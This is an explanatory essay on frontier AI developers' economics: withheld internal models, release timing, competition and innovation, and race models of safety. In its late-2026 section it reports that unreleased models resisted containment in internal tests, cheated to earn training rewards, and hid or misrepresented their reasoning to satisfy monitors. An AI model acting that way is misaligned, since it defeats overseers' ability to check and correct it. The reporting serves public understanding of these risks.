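If the new model is no use for research, the developer does best to sell access to it. If the model doubles what researchers get out of each chip, the block of chips is worth more in research. Research becomes the better use once the model makes it about 1.7 times as productive (500 ÷ 300).

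That decides only what happens to the spare chips. The developer also has to decide which model to give the customers it keeps serving. Say it serves them with two other blocks. Moving those customers from the old model to the new one adds 100 per block, or 200 a month. But if the release helps rivals enough to cut the developer's lead by three days, and takes up staff time worth another day of progress, it has a one-off cost of 4 × 60 = 240.

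A release that adds *g* a month and costs *F* once pays only if the model will stay on sale for more than *F* ÷ *g* months before something better replaces it. Here that is 240 ÷ 200, or 1.2 months. A developer that finishes a new model every four months should release this one, but a developer whose AI researchers produce a better model every month should skip it and keep selling the old one. Faster progress can therefore make release less profitable even when customers like each new model as much as the last.

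Now suppose a rival starts selling a model as good as the new one. Customers leave the old model, and its earnings fall from 400 per block to 100. If the developer could still earn 500 per block with the new model, releasing it would add 800 a month and recover the cost in nine days. The cost would probably be lower too, because the rival has less left to learn. In this example, a rival forces the developer to release the new model by releasing its own, but not by building one and keeping it to itself.

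The 60 a day in the example is the assumed value of reaching the next model sooner. That money usually has to come from selling the next model or a later one. A developer can keep delaying a release for research only while someone is willing to fund the delay.

### The gap in late 2026

The internal-external gap is the difference in capability between the best model a developer uses itself and the best it sells. It can arise because a developer releases its models late or never releases the best ones. *Model access for third parties* ranks the causes of such gaps by likely severity and puts non-release above delay.

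Anthropic confirmed such a gap in August 2026, when its risk report described an unreleased system, Model 2, that was more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Staff used it heavily to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the company meant it for internal use only. Anthropic called Model 2 a noticeable improvement for its own purposes but a smaller jump than Mythos Preview had been, so the gap was modest that summer. Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* (2026) reported an unconfirmed theory from the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic had already trained a "Mythos 2" and was using it to train a "Mythos 3".

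Models were meanwhile taking over more of the research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Leading the work means making the more consequential decisions, such as the direction of the research, according to Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026). People still directed most of the company's research computing. AI-driven work used about 12% of it in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

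It is harder to tell how much this sped up the research. Anthropic said in its August report that AI had not yet doubled its pace of progress, though it was less confident of that than before. If the same were true of research per chip, the worked example would fall between its two research rows, near the point where research overtakes sales.

By November the gap seems to have grown. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sold. According to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, many employees no longer believe that anyone can release these models safely. In internal tests the models were difficult or impossible to contain. They had become better at cheating to earn rewards in training, and the most advanced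 ones sometimes hid their reasoning or misrepresented it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

Some staff thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. Another group wanted to keep future frontier models inside the companies and offer outsiders products built on them, for uses such as business, science and mathematics.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. It had already delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

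Mills's sources are anonymous, and people who are alarmed may be more willing to talk to a reporter. But published proofs also show how powerful the models are. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a question about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems. In both cases the company published the results but did not release the model, much like the imaginary firm that runs its speech recogniser on its own premises and sells the transcripts.

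According to the Axios report, many of the employees building these models want to withhold them for safety reasons rather than financial ones, and several feared that executives would choose profit over safety. That fear makes sense only if releasing the models would still be profitable, so the report is weak evidence that the payoff premise has already failed.

### Why the gap might widen

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in December that financial incentives will soon also favor keeping models internal. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, wants a rule requiring developers to release a model before using it to build the next one. He supports the rule partly by describing what the leading company would do without it.

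Patel expects the gap between internal and public models to grow even if developers release their models as quickly as they do now, because they will make more progress during each month of delay. Suppose a company always releases a model four months after finishing it. If AI triples the speed of research, the company will make as much progress in those four months as it used to make in a year, so its customers will be further behind its own staff.

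He also expects the delay to lengthen. A public launch needs classifiers, user interfaces, secure arrangements with cloud companies, and legal and publicity work. It also needs extra training in skills that customers want but AI researchers don't, such as designing slides or making animated videos. All of this slows down recursive self-improvement, so a company racing to reach superintelligence has a growing reason to avoid that work.

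Patel thinks AI is a year or two away from doing some office jobs from start to finish. After that, each new release might visibly put another group of people out of work, and companies may fear a hostile public or government. Using the same model only inside the company would attract much less attention.

Patel argues that the benefits of release shrink at the same time, because reaching superintelligence first would earn far more than a little extra use of today's models. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes his evidence, which comes from a leaked letter by the investment fund Situational Awareness. According to the letter, Anthropic's own staff and systems accounted for roughly a third of all use of Claude, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year. The fund also estimated that more than 70% of Anthropic's computing went on training, experiments or the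 company's own use of Claude, which fits the split that Anthropic gave in its filing. Patel concludes that the developers are "RSI companies that happen to be serving users on the way" (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement).

Anthropic has told investors something similar. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and notes the company's claim that it will lose to rivals if it fails to do this. If that claim is right, competition puts heavy pressure on Anthropic to use its best model for research, but the claim has much less bearing on whether anyone else should get to use that model.

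The scenario *AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes how such a company might behave. Its fictional leader, OpenBrain, finishes a powerful model in January 2027 and doesn't release it, officially because it is dangerous but also because the company wants to concentrate on research. It builds a stronger model in March and withholds that too. It doesn't release anything until July, when competitors release models close to what OpenBrain had in January and it responds with a smaller, cheaper version of its best system. By then it is six months ahead of what its rivals sell, and it again builds the next generation in secret.

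The same logic applies in the worked example, where the old product sells well enough until a rival matches the new one. Google did much the same in 2023, when it answered ChatGPT with a chatbot based on a smaller version of LaMDA. The main difference in the scenario is that OpenBrain's withheld models keep extending its lead, while LaMDA did not help Google build a better model.

So far, real leads have been much shorter than OpenBrain's. OpenAI, for example, took three weeks to match Mythos Preview. Patel's argument is about a company far enough ahead to ignore competitors, and in 2026 no developer clearly was. Recursive self-improvement might create such a lead if the company with the best model also improves fastest. But if several companies start recursive self-improvement at about the same time, they may stay as close together as they are now.

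### Why developers still need customers

Research on this scale is expensive. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You calculated for the research group Epoch AI that Anthropic was spending almost $40 billion a year on computing by the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in 2023. OpenAI's computing spending was tripling each year.

Anthropic could pay such bills without customers for a while. Sacra reports that the company had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. That would cover 3.3 years of computing at the current rate, or about 15 months if spending kept quadrupling each year. Anthropic has also signed contracts for chips and data centres worth about $895 billion, nearly half of it due before 2031. It could easily afford to keep a model internal for a few months, but doing so for several years would require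 revenue or investors willing to wait years for a return.

| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue in the quarter | 17.0 |
| Computing and infrastructure costs in the quarter | 9.9 |
| Cash and short-term investments, 30 September | 131.9 |
| Contract payments due in the following 12 months | 69.8 |

OpenAI depends on outside money even more. In 2025 it took in $13.07 billion and had costs of $34 billion, according to accounts that reached the press and are summarised in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Nearly half of those costs went to Microsoft, its largest computing supplier.

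Income from customers also weakens the claim that selling takes computing power away from research. Selling does so within a month, because the number of chips is fixed, but over a year a developer that earns $5 from each dollar of computing it sells can buy more chips with the proceeds. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, which left plenty for them to buy. Their growing revenue and funding let them add computing faster than the world's supply grows.

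Buying more computing with the revenue from release is getting more expensive. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that about half of Anthropic's computing bill in the third quarter was for short-term capacity, which cost significantly more than its long-term contracts. Computing costs rose from 48% of revenue to 58%. Anthropic expects to replace the expensive capacity as its own data centres open. But if the leading developers eventually use most of the world's chips, extra revenue will no longer buy much more computing, and every chip that serves a customer will be one fewer for research.

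Anthropic's shareholders have little formal power to demand a release. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust can choose a majority of the directors. The law also requires Anthropic to weigh its shareholders' interests against a public purpose. But investors can refuse to supply more money, and Anthropic plans to raise a great deal more.

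Customers can also leave quickly. Many businesses use both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Sacra says they move work between them as each new release changes which model does a task best. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July, its annualised revenue rose by 35% in part of one quarter, to more than $40 billion, according to Financial Times figures that Willison (2026) collected. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, partly, according to Mowshowitz, because its models had become less attractive than its competitors'.

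In June the policy writer Dean Ball, whom Willison quotes, explained why even a short delay hurts developers. They recover much of the cost of training a frontier model in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink, so each week of delay uses up part of the best selling period. Ball was criticising the US government's restrictions on releases, but the same reasoning applies to a developer that delays by choice. It also complicates his argument, because faster progress would shorten the selling period, and at some point it may be too short to justify a launch.

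Public use also improves models. Millions of people bring problems that no research team would think of, and their complaints show a developer where its model fails. A company can also train on some of their conversations. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) includes this in a hypothetical company report, where about a tenth of the computing that serves customers also feeds back into training. Staff can give a model plenty of practice in programming and AI research, but they can't replace the experience it would get from accountants, nurses and lawyers. A developer that never released its models might build one that was excellent at AI research but mediocre at everything else.

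These are good reasons to keep selling a model, but not always the best one. A developer can collect revenue and conversations from an older model as long as it compares well with what others sell. The strongest model may not be the one most customers want. The Financial Times reported, in the headline of the article Willison drew on, that Anthropic's best model was struggling to attract users while cheaper tools thrived. Anthropic also planned to keep Model 2 internal during the quarter in which its growth slowed, although it released other new models in September.

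Competition therefore pushes developers much harder to build models and use them internally than to release them. The pressure to release depends on what rivals have put on the market, because a developer doesn't lose customers to a model its rival keeps secret. If all the leading developers hold back their best systems, each can keep its customers with a product slightly better than the others', while their internal models move further ahead of what they sell. That could last until a company with less to gain from secrecy, like Stability AI in 2022, releases a model close to the leaders' internal ones.

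## Does more competition make progress faster?

The acceleration premise is that rivalry makes developers build their best models sooner, which could bring the Singularity closer even if they never sold those models. Economists find that competition usually speeds up innovation in other industries, although too much may slow it down. In AI, the effect of rivalry is hard to separate from everything else that has made progress fast.

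### Patent races

In the simplest models of a research race, several firms look for the same discovery and the first to find it takes the whole prize. A firm that succeeds at a rate of 0.5 a year waits two years on average. If a second firm works independently at the same rate, their combined rate is 1 a year and the average wait for the first success falls to one year. With *n* firms that each succeed at a rate *h*, the expected wait is 1 ÷ (*nh*).

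| Firms | Expected wait | Time saved by the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 months | |
| 2 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 4 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 8 | 3 months | 3 months |

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modeled such a race by assuming that each firm pays for its research at the start. In this model, a firm with more rivals invests less because it is less likely to win, but the industry as a whole still makes the discovery sooner. Tom Lee and Louis Wilde (1980) assumed instead that firms pay as they go and stop when someone wins, and found that each firm then spends at a faster rate when it has more rivals.

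Adding competitors to speed up progress also duplicates work. Suppose a laboratory costs $30 million to set up. A second firm brings the discovery forward by a year, but one of the two laboratories produces nothing of value. The waste is smaller when firms pay as they go, because one firm spending $10 million a year for two years spends as much in total as two firms each spending $10 million for one year. AI developers are closer to the first case, because they commit to chips and data centres in advance and don't stop when a rival succeeds. For example, OpenAI still needed its own model after Anthropic had built Claude Mythos.

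The arithmetic also assumes that a new rival adds to the total research effort. If two laboratories split one budget, each with half the staff and half the chance of success, they will make the discovery no sooner than one laboratory would. The models also leave out quality. Structural biologists who face more competition finish sooner but do less careful work.

These models also assume, unrealistically for AI, that a firm's past research has no effect on its chance of success today, so no firm can pull ahead. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* finds that when experience does count, a follower may give up even if its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's. It keeps competing only if it can jump ahead. Experience clearly counts in AI, especially when a company uses its current AI system to help build the next one, so the effect of competition depends partly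 on whether followers can still overtake the leader.

### The inverted U

A firm's incentive to innovate depends on both what it earns now and what it would earn after innovating. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) models this with industries of two firms that are either level or one step apart. Suppose a firm one step ahead earns 100 and the firm behind it earns nothing. Two level firms can share the 100 if they barely compete, but will lose most of it in a price war if customers switch easily.

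| | Weak competition | Strong competition |
|---|---|---|
| Profit of each level firm | 50 | 5 |
| Gain to a level firm from moving ahead | 50 | 95 |
| Gain to a laggard from drawing level | 50 | 5 |

Strong competition pushes firms with equally good technology to escape it by innovating. But it discourages firms that have fallen behind, because catching up would only put them in a price war.

Competition also affects how often firms are evenly matched. When competition is weak, evenly matched firms are slow to pull ahead of each other, so most industries have such firms, and more competition makes them innovate more. When competition is very strong, one firm soon gets ahead and the other has little reason to catch up. Most industries then have a firm that lags behind, and more competition slows innovation. As competition increases, innovation therefore rises and then falls, in the shape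 of an upside-down U.

Aghion and colleagues tested this on 311 companies listed in London, from 17 industries, between 1973 and 1994. They counted each industry's American patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. Their measure of competition, *c*, is 1 minus the industry's average profit margin, so *c* = 1 means that firms earn no margin at all. Their preferred estimate was

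log of expected patents = 387.46*c* − 204.55*c*² + effects for each industry and year.

The curve peaks at *c* = 0.947, or a margin of about 5%. An industry with a 10% margin would produce about 36% fewer weighted patents than one at the peak, and an industry with no margin about 44% fewer.

Innovation can also change competition, since a successful inventor may drive out its rivals. To account for this, the study used changes in competition caused by government policy, such as Margaret Thatcher's privatisations and the European single market, and the estimates hardly changed.

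Later studies, reviewed in Griffith and Van Reenen's *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* (2021), disagree about the shape of the curve. Hashmi found that competition was associated with less innovation in American data, perhaps because American rivals are less evenly matched than British ones. Beneito and colleagues found that it was associated with more innovation in Spain, where fear of bankruptcy may push lagging firms to innovate. Correa argued that the original result came from ignoring a break in 1982, when the United States set up a new court for patent appeals. Competition was associated with more innovation before that date and had no relationship with innovation afterwards.

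Griffith, who co-wrote the 2005 paper, and Van Reenen think that the inverted U has held up reasonably well, but that the relationship between competition and innovation is more often positive than negative. Studies of antitrust enforcement are also split. Innovation rose substantially after the US government broke up AT&T, the company that had shelved the answering machine. But a study of American cartels found more innovation while the cartels operated than after prosecutors ended them, apparently because higher profits helped pay for research.

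None of these industries looks much like frontier AI. OpenAI wouldn't fit on the 2005 curve, because its costs in 2025 were more than twice its revenue. But the reasoning may still apply. Developers that are nearly level should try hard to get ahead, and the others may get discouraged if one pulls too far in front.

### Leads and lags between AI developers

In March 2026, Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were almost level on a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. Their scores were within 25 points of one another (Stanford HAI, 2026). The scores work like chess ratings, so a 25-point lead means people prefer the leader's answer about 54% of the time.

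Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year after its release in March 2023. According to Epoch AI, the longest lead since then, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. From August 2025 to April 2026, a new model took the top score about every six weeks.

| Date | Model with the new top score | Score |
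|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 150.0 |
| 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | 150.5 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 153.4 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 154.7 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | 155.9 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 157.9 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 161.3 |

Most of these leads were short because OpenAI overtook its own models, so they don't prove that rivals were catching up quickly. A better measure is how long a rival took to reach the leader's score. Anthropic passed GPT-5.2 Pro after eight weeks and GPT-5.4 Pro after twelve, and it came within 0.3 points of GPT-5.5 Pro after seven. The scores have margins of error of several points, so the exact order means little. The index also leaves out nearly all unreleased models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which GPT-5.5 matched in cybersecurity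 after three weeks.

Open-weight models are further behind. According to Epoch AI, the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, and the gap has widened slightly since October 2025. In cybersecurity, the lag was six to seven months in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

So far, the laggards have not given up, although the inverted U suggests they might. China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, yet they keep releasing models a few months behind. Meta has spent heavily to catch up. xAI came closest to retreating when it decided to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic, but it was expanding a larger one at the same time. Followers probably persist because catching up in AI is cheaper than leading and because several of them can fund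 it from other businesses.

Developers now release models often. OpenAI released five successors to GPT-5 in the eight and a half months to April 2026, or one every seven weeks. Anthropic replaced its largest public model about every nine weeks between May 2025 and June 2026. OpenAI's five releases raised its score by an average of less than two points each, much like the slightly better speech recognisers that Kurzweil's company sold. Frequent releases get improvements to customers sooner, but a company can divide the same year's progress into two large releases or eight small ones. The number of releases therefore reflects how hard companies compete for customers more than how fast the technology improves.

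### What else has made AI progress fast?

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the top score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models work through a problem step by step before they answer. Models without this ability have improved by only 6 points a year, so the immediate cause of the faster progress was a new technique.

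Rivalry may have encouraged OpenAI to develop o1. Other companies had caught up with GPT-4 by about the spring of 2024, and OpenAI got ahead again with o1 a few months later, as a firm in the inverted-U model would try to do. During GPT-4's year in the lead, no company, including OpenAI, released a model with a higher score. OpenAI seems to have been in less of a hurry when it had no close rival. But it probably began its work on reasoning while it was still ahead, and it may have needed that year to build larger computers, so this evidence from one company is only suggestive.

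The case for competition is stronger when it comes to money. In Kurzweil's equations, competition can speed up progress only by raising spending on computing. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* reports that the combined capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle has grown by 70% a year since GPT-4 and reached nearly $500 billion in 2025. On that trend it would reach $770 billion in 2026, although the companies' own plans pointed to slightly less. Together, four of the five spent more than $130 billion in the first quarter alone, Goldman (2026) reported for Fortune. About three-quarters of this kind of spending goes to AI.

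Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has said the risk of investing too little is "dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". Silicon Canals points out that when every competitor thinks this way, total spending rises before anyone knows whether customers will want that much AI. A monopolist could wait to find out. But fear of rivals can't explain all of the investment, because customers' use of AI has been growing faster than the supply of chips to run it.

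The computing power used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, two years before ChatGPT began the commercial race. If rivalry were the main cause, we might expect growth to have sped up after 2022. But training costs rise 3.5-fold each year, and companies might not have kept paying them without competition.

Competition also affects prices. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of five to ten each year between April 2024 and November 2025. To work out why, they looked at open-weight models. Anyone can run these models, so sellers can't charge much more than their costs, and price falls mostly reflect better technology. After allowing for cheaper chips, they attributed a threefold annual fall to better methods. Competition's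 squeeze on profit margins mattered much less, although competition may also have been one reason developers worked so hard on cheaper methods.

The same study found that the cost of running the best models was rising 3- to 18-fold a year. On a test of graduate-level science, about half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending per question. Competition has therefore made existing abilities cheap very quickly, while the best models have improved partly because developers and customers were willing to pay more.

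AI's own contribution to research may soon affect the pace of progress more than competition does. Epoch AI found that the amount of work OpenAI's researchers give to coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month in the autumn of 2026. Greater use of AI doesn't necessarily mean faster discoveries, and Anthropic said in August that AI had not yet doubled the company's pace of progress. If AI comes to do most of the research, progress could accelerate whether there are five competing companies or only one, though rivalry would still push each company to hand its research over to AI sooner.

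### Would a monopolist go faster?

Competition divides the world's AI chips among companies that repeat much of one another's work. At the end of 2025, the equivalent of about 16 million Nvidia H100 chips was running. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 1.7 million of these, Anthropic at least 1 million, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Together with the AI laboratories of Google and Meta, they probably used fewer than 8 million.

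A company that took over all five would have had less than five times as many chips as OpenAI. Since training runs have been growing fivefold a year, the merger would have gained it less than one year of normal growth. Even a monopolist with every AI chip in the world would have gained only about 17 months. These figures are rough, but the gain would come only once, while the effect of higher or lower investment builds up every year.

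The monopolist would also duplicate less work, because its researchers could share ideas. Competing developers have become more secretive. According to AlgeriaTech, AI companies' average score on a disclosure index fell from 58 to 40 out of 100, and 80 of the 95 most notable models of 2025 came without their training code. Each company now has to repeat experiments that failed elsewhere, and only its own staff benefit from its best unreleased model. A single owner could let every researcher use that model. This advantage would grow if AI took over the research, because each improvement would speed up the search for the next.

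The leading developers have stayed close to one another despite their secrecy, though, so many important ideas must either leak or occur to several teams at once. A single company would also try fewer independent approaches. If Google had been the only developer in 2020, it might have taken longer to learn what GPT-3 showed about the value of very large models.

A monopolist could therefore be faster if it knew what to build and wanted to build it as quickly as possible. Its main weakness is motive, because the replacement effect would reduce its incentive to innovate and it would have no rival to fall behind if it cut its research budget. These weaker incentives might matter little to a company pursuing superintelligence for its own sake.

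### Progress in AI and progress in the economy

Faster progress in AI does not necessarily make the economy grow faster. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus defined an economic singularity as a point after which growth rises sharply because improvements in computing and AI spread through the economy. He proposed several tests of whether this point was near and concluded that it was not.

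The tests depend on how easily computing can replace everything else. Suppose a repair takes ten hours, four for diagnosis on a computer and six for physical work. If AI makes the diagnosis instant, the job takes six hours and output per hour rises by 67%. Even a perfect AI could not raise output per hour further unless machines also did the physical work. In the 2017 version of the paper, Nordhaus looked for a similar limit in 89 categories of American consumer spending since 1929. When a category became cheaper, people generally spent a smaller share of their money on it, so the sectors that improved fastest did not come to dominate the economy.

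Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* notes that four of Nordhaus's six predictions failed when he checked them, including the prediction that productivity growth would rise. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* has since updated three of them.

| Sign of an approaching economic singularity | Evidence in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Not tracked, because it is hard to measure |
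| Productivity growth rises | Neutral |
| A larger share of income goes to owners of capital | Strong |
| Capital grows faster than output | Not tracked, because it could go either way |
| Computers and software make up more of all capital | Mild to strong, depending on the measure |
| Official accounts miss more of the growth | Not tracked, because it is hard to measure |

The laboratory saw "no decisive evidence of transformation" across its twelve indicators. The strong result for capital's share of income continues a trend that began long before modern AI. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the laboratory, was more optimistic in February. He estimated that American productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, up from an average of 1.4% over the previous decade, according to Fortune (2026). At 2.7% a year, output per hour doubles in 26 years instead of 50. That would be a large improvement but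 far short of a singularity, and Brynjolfsson wanted to see several more periods of growth before calling it a trend.

A Singularity in Vinge's sense would also show up late in these figures, because a developer could have a superhuman model working on its successor while the rest of the economy used something much weaker. Competition to release models, with the falling prices that come with it, probably raises ordinary productivity more than competition to build them does.

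Eventually, though, AI developers may need the economy to grow faster. Epoch AI estimated spending on AI chips and data centres at close to $1 trillion a year in 2026, or about 3% of American output. Once the leading developers use most of the world's chips, they can keep quadrupling their computing power each year only if that spending more than doubles annually. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically. Otherwise, growth in computing power will slow even if competition is fierce, and faster progress will have to come from better ideas, which AI may be supplying by then.

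## Does competition make developers take less care?

A developer that wants to finish sooner can hire more people, buy more chips or spend less time checking its work. The developer loses least by checking less, because other people would suffer much of the harm if something went wrong. Theory and a large study of biologists both suggest that close rivalry makes people less careful. There is less evidence on AI companies, and it is more mixed.

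### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of the problem. Several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

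A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, no matter which team causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and it considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as possible, but every precaution makes it easier to overtake. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team has two options:

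- It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability *s*, so this is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the second team.
- It can overtake by being less careful. To make up for its lower capability, it has to cut its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, so winning is worth about *s* − Δ.

The second team benefits from overtaking if *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or complete safety if its lead is at least as large as *e*. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, explaining that at this level the second team's gain from winning no longer makes up for the extra risk.

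With *e* = 0.5, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60%. To win, the second team would have to cut its safety to 0.2, and it values a 20% chance of its own success no more than a 40% chance of a rival's. If the lead is 0.4, the leader can choose 0.8 and the risk falls to 20%. With a lead of 0.5 or more, there is no risk.

In this model, the danger comes from having a competitor close behind. The leading AI developers were very close in 2026, when OpenAI took three weeks to match Claude Mythos in cybersecurity.

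### More teams and more information

To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues assign each team a random capability between 0 and μ. Skill matters more than risk-taking when μ is large, but when μ is small, a team that is not very good at building AI can still win by taking risks. The average gap between the best two of *n* teams is μ ÷ (*n* + 1), so adding teams shrinks the gap.

The paper compares three situations. In one, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. In another, each team knows only its own capability, and in the last, everyone knows everything. With *e* = 0.5, the paper's formulas give these risks of disaster:

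| What the teams know | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 4 | Five teams, μ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 5% | 4% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 12% | 27% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the winner of a five-team race is unlikely to be weak.

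The race also tends to be more dangerous when teams know more about where they stand. A team that knows nothing about its position weighs a small gain in its chance of winning against the chance of spoiling a victory it would have had anyway. A leader that can see a rival just behind it has a much stronger reason to cut corners. But compared with each team knowing only its own capability, making every team's capability public makes the race safer when μ = 1 and more dangerous when μ = 4.

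In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to the top row, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which methods would work. Test scores and leaderboards have since moved developers towards the bottom row, at least for the models they sell. They know much less about one another's internal models.

The paper's suggestions follow from its formulas. Teams could merge, build trust to reduce enmity, or favour research methods in which skimping on precautions gives little advantage.

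### What changes if the assumptions change

The model's results depend on safety always slowing developers down. This is partly true of real AI systems. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing its models need, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). But some precautions speed up a release. Anthropic could sell Fable 5 to the public in June because it had built classifiers to block dangerous requests.

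The model also assumes a single race with one winner, in which each team chooses its level of safety once and cannot make agreements. It leaves out regulators, courts and customers. Newer models change some of these assumptions, and their results differ on whether the fear of disaster slows anyone down.

Investors who face an uncertain and irreversible decision usually do better to wait, especially if a mistake would be expensive. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that this reasoning fails in a race to build AI as capable as humans, because a catastrophe would hit every competitor. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a disaster in which each of two firms would lose 1,000, whichever of them builds the system. The firm that builds first earns 100 and the other earns 20. After subtracting the expected loss of 100, going first is worth 100 − 100 = 0 and going second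 is worth 20 − 100 = −80. Going first would still be better by 80 if each firm stood to lose a million, because the expected loss is the same whichever firm goes first.

In the 2013 model, speeding up adds to the overall danger, because a team that overtakes the leader has to accept a higher risk than the leader was running. So the disagreement is about whether speeding up adds to the danger or only changes which company causes it. As in Grace's game about building a dangerous technology, a developer that expects its rivals to go ahead anyway has little reason to slow down.

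Some of the pressure to hurry would exist even without rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the incentive to race into discounting (a prize is worth less if it comes later), the harm a disaster would do to others, and the contest for the prize. A monopolist has no one to beat, but it may still be impatient and ignore most of the harm to the public.

The same paper describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. They can race forever if the risk is low, but continued racing is no longer an equilibrium if it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder to keep to a slower pace, which seems to contradict the 2013 result that information is dangerous. The likely explanation is that the teams in the older model choose only once. Firms that choose repeatedly can slow down together,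 but each must be able to tell whether the other has sped up.

Real people may not reason like the teams in any of these models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) paired participants and had them choose repeatedly between safe development and faster but riskier development, to test whether people respond mainly to the level of risk, their own taste for risk or their position in the race. As the title indicates, people who fell behind were the ones who turned to unsafe development. Similarly, the second team in the 2013 model has to be less careful than the leader to win. But participants in an experiment don't have investors, lawyers or a reputation to protect, and nobody gets hurt if they choose badly.

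Governments could face the same temptation as companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they thought they would otherwise fall behind a rival country. The 2013 model produces risks that high without unusual assumptions. In it, two teams with an enmity of 1 face a 20% risk even if the leader is ahead by 0.8.

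### Rushed work in structural biology

In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), the economists Hill and Stein measured both competition and care in structural biology. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which helps other scientists design drugs and vaccines. Most grow crystals of a protein, fire X-rays at them and fit a model of the protein's atoms to the resulting pattern. Better crystals and more patient fitting produce a more accurate structure, but they take time, and another team may publish the protein's structure first.

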